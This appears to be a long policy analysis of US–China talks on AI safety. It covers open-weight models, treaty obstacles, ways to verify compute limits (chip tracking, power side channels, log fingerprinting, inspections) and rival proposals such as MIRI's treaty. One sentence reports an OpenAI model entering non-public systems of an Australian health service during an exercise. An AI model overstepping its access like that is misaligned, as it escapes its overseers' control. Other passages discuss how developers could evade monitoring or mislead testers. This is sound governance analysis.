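Separating chips from safety therefore suits Washington better than Beijing, whose negotiators may value chip access most. According to Asia Times, the commentator Chen Xia predicted in July that the talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses" because the Americans would not compromise on technology or export controls.

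American chips may also give Washington less leverage than they used to. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was building its own supply (AsiaOne). He also thought China was many years behind. If he is right on both points, Beijing is willing to sacrifice a lot to avoid depending on the United States, and an offer of second-tier chips probably would not persuade it to accept a binding limit on Chinese AI.

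### Open-weight models

A rule about releasing models would mostly affect China. Almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most American frontier models are closed, available only through the developer's service. Chinese companies publish their models partly to get them into as many products as possible, at home and abroad.

For instance, the two governments might agree that no company may release a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A closed American model could contain detailed knowledge of viruses and still pass, because its developer can make it refuse, watch for suspicious users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Users of an open Chinese model could remove the refusals, and its developer couldn't recall the copies. The only dependable way for it to pass would be to lack the ability altogether. The same rule would therefore be much harder for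 Chinese companies to satisfy.

MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure on open models as an indirect way to limit its competitiveness. They would prefer that the two countries jointly study how to make open models safe, which remains an unsolved technical problem. That is a good subject for a dialogue, but dangerous releases would continue during the research.

American policy also makes the demand awkward. In 2025 the Trump administration praised open models for their "geostrategic value", and in September 2026 Bessent said the United States needed more of them to counter China, ABC News reports. If American companies follow his advice, a limit on open release would burden the two countries more equally, and it would also face new opponents in Washington.

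### What Washington can promise at home

A government can hardly promise other countries something its own policy rejects. Trump's Executive Order 14409 creates no power to license AI models, so an American negotiator could not honestly promise that companies would test every frontier model before release. A president could not fix this just by signing a treaty, because many treaties do not bind American companies until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as a 2008 Supreme Court ruling made clear. If Congress failed to pass that law, the United States would still be in breach of the treaty, because a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse.

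Congress has not passed a law making the promises binding. According to KSL, bipartisan Senate negotiations on AI regulation had stalled by the end of September, and Senator Ted Cruz hoped to resume them after the November elections. A bill would also need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax".

Washington has more power over companies than its official policy suggests. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a setback for stable governance, and it was an improvised use of a trade law. But if the government can get a company to withdraw a frontier model in an afternoon, it could promise Beijing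 more than it admits. It could also make commitments about its own conduct, such as how its armed forces use AI or which tests a model must pass before federal agencies buy it.

The legal obstacles are lower in Beijing, where the leadership does not need an opposition party's votes. But the government would have to extend its rules to models that companies develop in-house and do not offer to the public, and persuade investment-seeking local officials to enforce them.

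### Secrecy and changes of mind

Two of the promises concern armed forces, the most secretive part of each state. A binding text on nuclear weapons would have to define human control, including where a human must intervene between a radar signal and a launch. To agree on that point, American and Chinese negotiators would have to describe their warning systems, and an enemy could use the description to attack those systems. China has the smaller arsenal and relies more on secrecy to protect it.

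The governments could avoid some of this by making a rule about people instead of software, such as requiring a named officer to approve each strike and keep a record. This rule would be specific enough to write into a treaty, but neither side could easily check whether the other was following it.

A promise also has to outlast the leader who made it. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His own position on guardrails has also shifted. On 24 September he expected no moves towards them at the summit, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, he called for cooperation on superintelligence.

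Making a commitment legally binding does less to stop a country from leaving than one might expect. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, a political commitment that China had helped to negotiate, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A year later he withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1988, after accusing Russia of cheating. The treaty required six months' notice and a stated reason. These requirements did not prevent the withdrawal, but the notice gave Russia time to prepare, and similar notice could be valuable if an AI agreement collapsed.

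China's statements about AI have been more consistent, but Beijing can also end talks abruptly. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It could suspend the AI dialogue for similar reasons.

### Why ethics is harder to bind

A treaty on AI ethics would face all these obstacles and a few of its own. Governments disagree about the values, and even when they agree on a term, deciding whether a government has broken its promise can require judgment.

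Under a promise that AI systems will treat people fairly, each government could choose the definition of fairness that suited it and accuse the other of a breach. For example, a bank might use AI to assess 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and the system might correctly identify everyone who would repay, 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. If the bank lends to everyone who would repay, it approves 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. If it instead approves 35 people from each group, it rejects 15 people in the first who would repay and lends to 15 in the second who would not. Some people would call only the first policy fair, others would call only the second fair, and no system could satisfy both views.

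The two sides could also disagree about a test for dangerous abilities, but they could settle those disagreements in advance. If they agree on 50 questions about pathogens and a pass mark, for example, anyone with access to the model can score its answers.

The human rights treaties show how deeply the two countries disagree about values. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has done the reverse. Each has accepted legal duties only for the rights it emphasises, and AI ethics involves both kinds of rights.

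Reciprocity is also weaker for promises about ethics than for promises about safety. Washington would have a strong reason to retaliate if China released a model that helped criminals attack American hospitals. But if a Chinese city used a biased system to allocate housing, Americans might object, but they would lose nothing, and Washington would have little reason to respond by treating its own citizens unfairly.

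Even so, binding rules on AI ethics are possible among governments with more in common. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. The Biden administration signed it, but China did not. Some ethical duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, are precise enough for a treaty that both powers could join. China already requires these labels, and an inspector can check whether a video has one. Some safety promises are as vague as any promise of fairness, such as a promise to keep AI "under human control" that doesn't define control.

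### Can a political commitment work?

Some supporters of talks think a treaty is the wrong goal. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be close to impossible, but that Trump and Xi only needed to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries (ABC News). MacCarthy and Schonander go further and advise against seeking a binding treaty or even shared norms. They want regular exchanges between technical experts, along the parallel lines Sheehan proposes.

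Political commitments have practical advantages. They take days rather than years to make, and the two governments can revise them when a new model makes a threshold obsolete. They also let a president promise something the Senate would not approve.

The best precedent for non-binding promises is from the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons and invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two sides took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later doubted that Russia had made all the cuts it had promised.

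Both leaders had their own reasons to act, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and neither wanted small nuclear weapons to end up with rebels or criminals. By contrast, China had been gaining from the theft by hacking that it promised to stop in 2015. Political commitments seem to hold when each side would want to keep them anyway. This applies much more to commitments on preventing criminal misuse of AI than to commitments on the race for the most powerful model.

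MacCarthy and Schonander offer the nuclear statement of 2024 as the model for AI. They argue that Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce it, since each had decided separately that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. No public evidence suggests that either country has broken the promise. Trump has not repudiated it, and if Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, he has extended it to other military action. A month after Lima, Congress wrote a similar principle into its annual defence act, which gives the American promise some support in domestic law.

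This promise is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody outside the two militaries could tell if one of them had broken it, and neither is known to have changed anything to keep it. But it still has some value. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to let machines do more. The Pentagon has also reported that China is preparing to be able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which leaves people less time to decide. Xi has publicly ruled out the most dangerous way to save time, which is to let machines make the decision.

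A promise to hold back a finished AI model would be much harder to keep than the Lima promise. Few leaders want to let a computer decide whether to start a nuclear war, so the Lima promise is fairly easy to keep. A government that kept a powerful model off the market would give up sales, influence and perhaps its lead, and it would be more tempted to break the promise with each week that its rival seemed to be catching up.

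## How compliance could be checked

That temptation would be weaker if each government could see what its rival was doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) recounts that Vice President JD Vance, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its promise. It doesn't require trust, and it never gives certainty. Suppose the two governments promise that no company will use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. A check's value depends on what it lets the other side observe (buildings, chips, electricity, computer code), how likely it is to reveal a breach, and how soon. A check that takes six months to reveal a 100-day training run comes too late to stop it.

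How compliance could be checked also depends on which secrets the check exposes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who can read a company's code can say with confidence what its chips are doing, but could also steal the code.

### How a check changes the race

In the earlier example, where winning the race alone is dangerous, each side does better by holding back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. Suppose Washington puts that chance at only 40%, and the two governments then agree on inspections that would reveal cheating half the time and never raise a false alarm.

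If Washington initially sees a 40% chance that China is holding back, then in 100 such cases China would be holding back in 40 and cheating in 60. Inspectors who catch half of all cheating would find nothing in the 40 honest cases and nothing in 30 of the others. After a clean inspection, the chance that China is holding back is therefore 40 in 70, or 57%, which is high enough to make restraint Washington's better choice. If Washington had started at 20%, the inspectors would have needed to catch three quarters of the cheating.

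*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by Chinese and Western scholars, also argues that verification works by raising each country's confidence that the others are complying.

Inspections can also deter cheating. In the version of the example where winning is safe, racing alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 3, so a side gains by cheating. Suppose the honest side has a probability *d* of discovering the cheating early enough to start racing again, which leaves the cheater with 1. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, on average. If *d* is at least one half, cheating is worth no more than joint restraint.

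Compliance checks should be judged by their chance of catching a country that cheats in the way least likely to be detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes checking the computing that a country declares from making sure it has no undeclared computing. If, for example, inspectors would catch 95% of false records at known sites but find only 20% of hidden sites, a country that wanted to cheat would do better to build a hidden site.

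### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Satellite photography needs none, inspectors need permission to enter, and some other methods need special rules about the hardware.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power use and trade records | Large sites, and who owns most chips | Small or well-hidden sites, and what the chips are doing | In use |
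| Inspections | The number of chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites, and most of what the chips compute | Ready if governments allow them |
| Records and devices on or near chips | Which jobs ran at a declared site | Undeclared sites | Months to years away |
| Shared model tests | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Models nobody submits, and abilities a model hides | Small pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any breach | Small, loyal teams | Ready, but of uncertain value |

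Trade records already link most frontier AI chips to their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located sites that hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

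New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. As China builds its own chip supply, they would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

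Analysts who search satellite images for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-type chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the rooftop equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

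Power records are similarly limited as a way to identify data centres. Unlike offices, data centres use electricity at a steady rate day and night, but refrigerated warehouses do too. Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from ordinary customers. Foreign analysts would also have to get the records from the local power company.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could build data centres underground or underwater. But the effort to hide a site can also expose it, since few companies know how to build an underwater data centre and an employee of one might talk.

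### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer breaks the 10²⁶-operation limit using chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves at 40% of its theoretical speed.

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips

At 10 MW for every 10,000 chips, the site would draw about 29 MW, roughly as much as 24,000 American homes. That is nearly three times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, so an intelligence agency could examine every one. The developer would also have to buy the chips, connect them to a power supply and hire people to run them.

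A determined government might still manage it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. The million chips that might be unaccounted for would be enough for 34 such runs at once.

The developer could also split the work among 30 sites of about 1,000 chips, each with cooling equipment like a hotel's. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that some training methods need so little communication between sites that each site's computing and data traffic could look like ordinary work unrelated to AI.

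Cheating also becomes easier over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 next year, slightly too few for satellites to detect reliably. At the fastest rate, it would take fewer than 500. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow more dangerous models every year, while lowering the limit would make it harder to check.

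Lower limits are already under discussion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. They set a limit of 10²³ for post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves an existing model. Chips of the same speed would need far smaller sites to break these limits:

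| Training | Operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run above | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| MIRI's limit on training | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| MIRI's limit on post-training | 10²³ | 29 | 0.03 MW |

A company could break the post-training limit with 32 chips, which fit in four ordinary AI servers in a back room. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

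Everyday use of a finished model is even harder to detect. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that frontier-capable systems run on as few as 8 to 16 chips, although some designs need 72 or more. Barnett says that the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove that it had done so. Barnett concludes that preventing such a model from being trained would be much easier than controlling it afterwards.

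### What the chips are doing

Inspectors could start work almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The obstacle to inspections is getting states to permit them. None of the Chinese statements in MIRI's memo accepts foreign inspectors, and Barnett thinks states may refuse to open military data centres. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that they could admit inspectors later without revealing much else.

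*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could first test inspections, video checks and audits of cloud companies as ways to enforce its export controls. That would provide useful experience, but it could make a joint agreement harder to reach, because Beijing would first see these tools used to deny it chips.

An inspector can count 29,000 chips but can't see whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Their electricity use offers a clue. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains that training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as everyday use on the same amount, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust the model. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

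*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 to distinguish training from everyday AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It also tested four ways of disguising training. For three of them, a detector that had learned from the other disguises caught at least 99% of the training.

These results are promising, but they come from one chip in a laboratory. If a detector wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate jobs, a data centre running 10,000 such jobs a day would get 300 false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a test of Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened detector on recordings that differed from those it was trained on. The detector caught all three runs that hid training alongside other work, but it also flagged every sample of prefill, the ordinary step in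 which a model processes a user's prompt. The difference in recordings makes the test a little unfair, but real data centres will differ from the laboratory too.

Records could reveal more than electricity use. Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues describe schemes that would work roughly like this:

1. The operator logs every job, and a device on the network cables turns the data passing through into short codes, or fingerprints, that would change if anyone altered the data.
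2. Inspectors choose pieces of the log at random.
3. The operator sends the code and data for those pieces to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there run the pieces again, compare the results with the fingerprints and report only whether they match.

If the operator had falsified 1% of the log, a random sample of 300 pieces would include at least one false piece about 95% of the time. Neither government would see the other's models. But the scheme covers only declared sites, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* leaves the search for hidden ones to other methods.

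Researchers disagree about how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think that developers could design, build and install devices outside the chips within months of focused effort, and that the two countries could check data-centre computing within a few years. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain vulnerable to cheating until much more research is done. They also think precise checks might need a device for nearly every chip, which would mean making millions.

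Features built into chips could record even more, but each government would have to trust hardware from companies such as Nvidia or Huawei. Replacing older chips would also take years.

### Model tests and the people who run them

A safety test is useful only if inspectors test the same model that the developer releases. A developer could submit a harmless version and release another. To guard against this, inspectors could take a fingerprint of the tested model's parameters and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version.

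Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. American officials can therefore test them without asking permission, but Chinese officials can reach most American frontier models only through the developer's own service. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise testers who use its service and give them misleading answers.

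Confidential computing, a chip feature that runs an approved program on encrypted data, could make the arrangement more equal because neither side could read what the other supplied. For example, Beijing could provide secret questions about pathogens, an American company could provide its model, and both would see only the score. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government's hackers. They also warn that even a perfectly secure test might miss a dangerous ability, because the science of testing is young.

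People may be the best source of information available now. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. For a secret team of 20, the chance would be 18%. Neither figure is a forecast, because real colleagues influence and watch each other. Still, a government that wanted to cheat would want a small team, and small teams would become more practical if AI did more of the research.

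Inspectors could regularly interview staff in private about a narrow, agreed list of subjects, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. A Chinese engineer who reported the state to foreigners would still take an enormous risk. Intelligence agencies can recruit such people without the government's consent, but they often can't publish what they learn without exposing the source.

### Which promises are easiest to check

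| Promise, from easiest to hardest | Now | After several years of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The other side can repeat the test on open-weight models, but not reliably on closed ones | Yes, for released models |
| A limit on training | Only for very large runs that nobody has hidden well | Mostly, if inspectors also track chips |
| Warning of incidents | Only if somebody else notices the incident | Partly |
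| Human involvement in military decisions | Hardly at all | A little |

Testing before release comes first because the release is public. To check it, inspectors need only the model, the test and a dated fingerprint. They would miss models that a company uses internally and never releases, which could be the most dangerous kind.

Enforcing a limit on AI training depends on finding hidden chips. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort.

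They also consider sharing knowledge about AI risks verifiable now, within political limits. A promise to warn of incidents is harder to check, because a government has to share *every* serious incident, and its silence might mean that nothing has happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions a June case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the developer had not disclosed this and the Australians had not noticed, foreign governments would probably not have found out. And since the two governments have not publicly said which incidents call for a warning, Washington could not say that a missing warning broke the promise.

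The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is the hardest of the four to check. An inspector could read a log in which a named officer approved each strike, but the army could have written the log afterwards. A software update could also remove the officer from the process minutes after the inspector left. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" now and still "limited" after five years of work.

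How easily an ethical promise such as fairness could be checked depends on its wording. Baker and colleagues list respect for individual rights among the norms that governments could turn into rules about models and data. Inspectors could send a lending system 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity, and count how often it treats the two applications in a pair differently. For a public product, this would be about as easy as a safety test. It would be much harder for police or courts, which would have to give foreigners access to the systems they actually use. A general promise to use AI fairly would be even harder to check than the military promise, because the two governments have not agreed on what observation would count as a breach.

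### Germs and warheads

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Moscow officially blamed on contaminated meat until 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

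Nuclear inspections have worked better, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has something definite to count. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect within about a month if that much goes missing in its most readily usable form. A limit on AI training would need a similar figure, but nobody knows how many computing operations produce a dangerous model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible guide for AI.

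The International Atomic Energy Agency has had trouble finding hidden sites. Before 1991 it inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, sometimes in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. Governments responded in 1997 by agreeing on wider powers of access. Baker and colleagues add that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, which suggests that an international AI inspectorate would need help from those services too.

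Nuclear inspection is a reasonable precedent for a limit on large training runs, because training a frontier model, like making nuclear material, takes large sites, a lot of power and equipment from few suppliers. It is a misleading precedent for a limit on use, because a finished model can run in a small room and be copied, which makes it more like a stock of dangerous germs.

The IAEA is also an imperfect model for Washington and Beijing, because its compulsory inspections are mainly for countries without nuclear weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer model. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what left each plant but had no general right to see how it worked. A device on a data centre's outside cable would serve a similar purpose.

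### Safety research that rivals can share

The two countries could develop some of these tools together before they agree on any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether each kind of joint research could make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

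Researchers have found that joint work on verification and common protocols is the least risky kind of cooperation. A method for proving how many operations a training run used does not improve the model. A common definition of an AI incident, or a standard for protecting model parameters from theft, can be based on what both sides already know. Shared computing facilities are riskier because a partner could use them to build better models. Joint tests for biological or nuclear dangers are also riskier because good test questions can reveal what a government knows about weapons.

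Verification research has its own risks. An inspector might learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner who helped to design a verification device could build in a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Sharing this kind of work has Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The later Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with certified cameras of limited resolution. The United States and China could limit power meters in a similar way. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal from AI work lies below about 20 kilohertz, so a meter that recorded only those frequencies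 might distinguish training from everyday use while revealing less about the code.

Kyle Chan of Brookings has said cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. A more ambitious start could be modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site to compare their methods. Each country could run a training job of an agreed size at a civilian data centre, mix it with ordinary work, and let the other's engineers try to detect it with their own meters.

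## Rival proposals for what the two countries should aim at

Whether a joint experiment like that is worthwhile depends on what the two governments want to check. They would badly need it for a treaty that capped AI training, but could do without it for a dialogue without commitments. American and Chinese writers have proposed both, along with several plans in between.

### Compare tests and promise nothing

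MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. Either side could also contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. As in Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", the two governments would not trade concessions.

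The AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer suggest that such talks cover what the risks are and how best to reduce them, and MacCarthy and Schonander adopt both topics. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares testing a model to crash-testing a car. He would start with how to organise red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he would not let either side explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous.

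The plan assumes that each government already wants safer AI for its own reasons and mainly lacks the know-how. Sheehan thinks the Americans could learn too, because Chinese regulators have spent four years registering and testing models without dramatically slowing innovation.

Washington tried this in Geneva in 2024, but its experts wanted to discuss technical risks while the Chinese diplomats wanted to discuss chips. To avoid a repeat, MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that both delegations pair senior officials with real experts. Sheehan says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips. Singer thinks the Chinese side has changed since Geneva, and notes that an Anthropic co-founder called the results of the Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests similar to Anthropic's.

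The plan leaves each country to make all its own decisions, a more basic weakness that better attendance would not fix. The two governments could hold excellent meetings for years while their companies released dangerous models.

### A crisis mechanism with red lines

The industry analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, would go further. He proposes a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments also define red lines. These would cover AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use by third parties such as criminals.

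The incident channel agreed in September could become the first half of this plan. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would put the channel in civilian agencies, because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. The channel would cover accidents and misuse by non-state actors, and leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

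Red lines are the harder half. A ban on stealing models, for example, would ask Beijing to renounce something that it denies doing.

Triolo's plan assumes that both governments will keep talking when relations are at their worst. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* gives reasons to doubt this. Contacts suffered badly after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. A supporter could fairly reply that Chinese citizens died in both incidents, and that a warning about a gang of hackers would anger Beijing much less. But that means the channel would work best in the mildest crises.

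RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) proposes first putting the promise on nuclear weapons in writing and making it verifiable, then moving on to shared tests and red lines for AI in battle. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model exceeds the state of the art by a defined amount. Defenders would use the time to repair their systems, and China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's.

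### Limits later, from a longer lead

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favors negotiating limits on AI later. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing will not agree to meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander incorrectly present him as wanting to negotiate limits in the current dialogue.

He would therefore hold narrow talks on safety while closing every loophole in the chip controls, including smuggling and rented computing. He estimated in May that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China might then accept limits on its own AI in exchange for modest limits on America's. He expects that China would comply, for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

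The earlier example of the race supports half of this argument. With chip controls in place, Beijing needed to see a two-in-three chance that Washington would hold back, and Washington needed to see a one-in-three chance that Beijing would. Suppose the American lead grows so long that, if both sides race, the result is worth 2 to the United States and 0 to China, instead of 1 to each. The conditions for holding back become:

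- China: 3*p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 2*p*, so *p* must be at least one half
- United States: 3*p* + ½(1 − *p*) ≥ 2, so *p* must be at least three fifths

A longer US lead makes China more willing to make a deal, as McGuire expects, but it also makes the United States less willing, because a president with a two-year lead might well question whether to negotiate at all.

McGuire answers that the alternatives are worse. Washington could let China catch up and hope for goodwill, or wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change Beijing's mind. Other specialists disagree about whether safety talks require tighter or looser export controls, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

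Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, urged the two governments to start discussing how to "pace the frontier", meaning to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not want to wait for a longer lead, and it did not expect a treaty.

### A treaty that stops the race

A treaty to halt the most advanced AI is the most demanding proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft, which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the terms of a fuller version in 15 articles:

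- Training above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. GPT-4, released in 2023, used more than ten times as much.
- Governments would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips, and into training methods that need far less computing.
- A council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips and update the limits.
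- A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.
- Against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facility.

MIRI assumes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, so no country could gain by building it first. Someone who accepts this will find the treaty's drawbacks tolerable, but someone who puts the risk at a few per cent will see it as a ban on most of the AI industry's future products, enforced by bombing if necessary.

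Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their draft. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change matters quickly. MIRI also answers the objection that Beijing would never agree, using a memo of promising Chinese statements, but none of those statements accepts anything like the draft's terms.

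The consensus rule could also cause trouble, because either of the council's two members could block an inspection it disliked. The draft partly allows for this by having both countries keep watching each other with their own intelligence services.

### Sign nothing

Some Americans oppose any deal. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in 2026 that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". He thought even a channel for talks would probably involve intellectual property theft.

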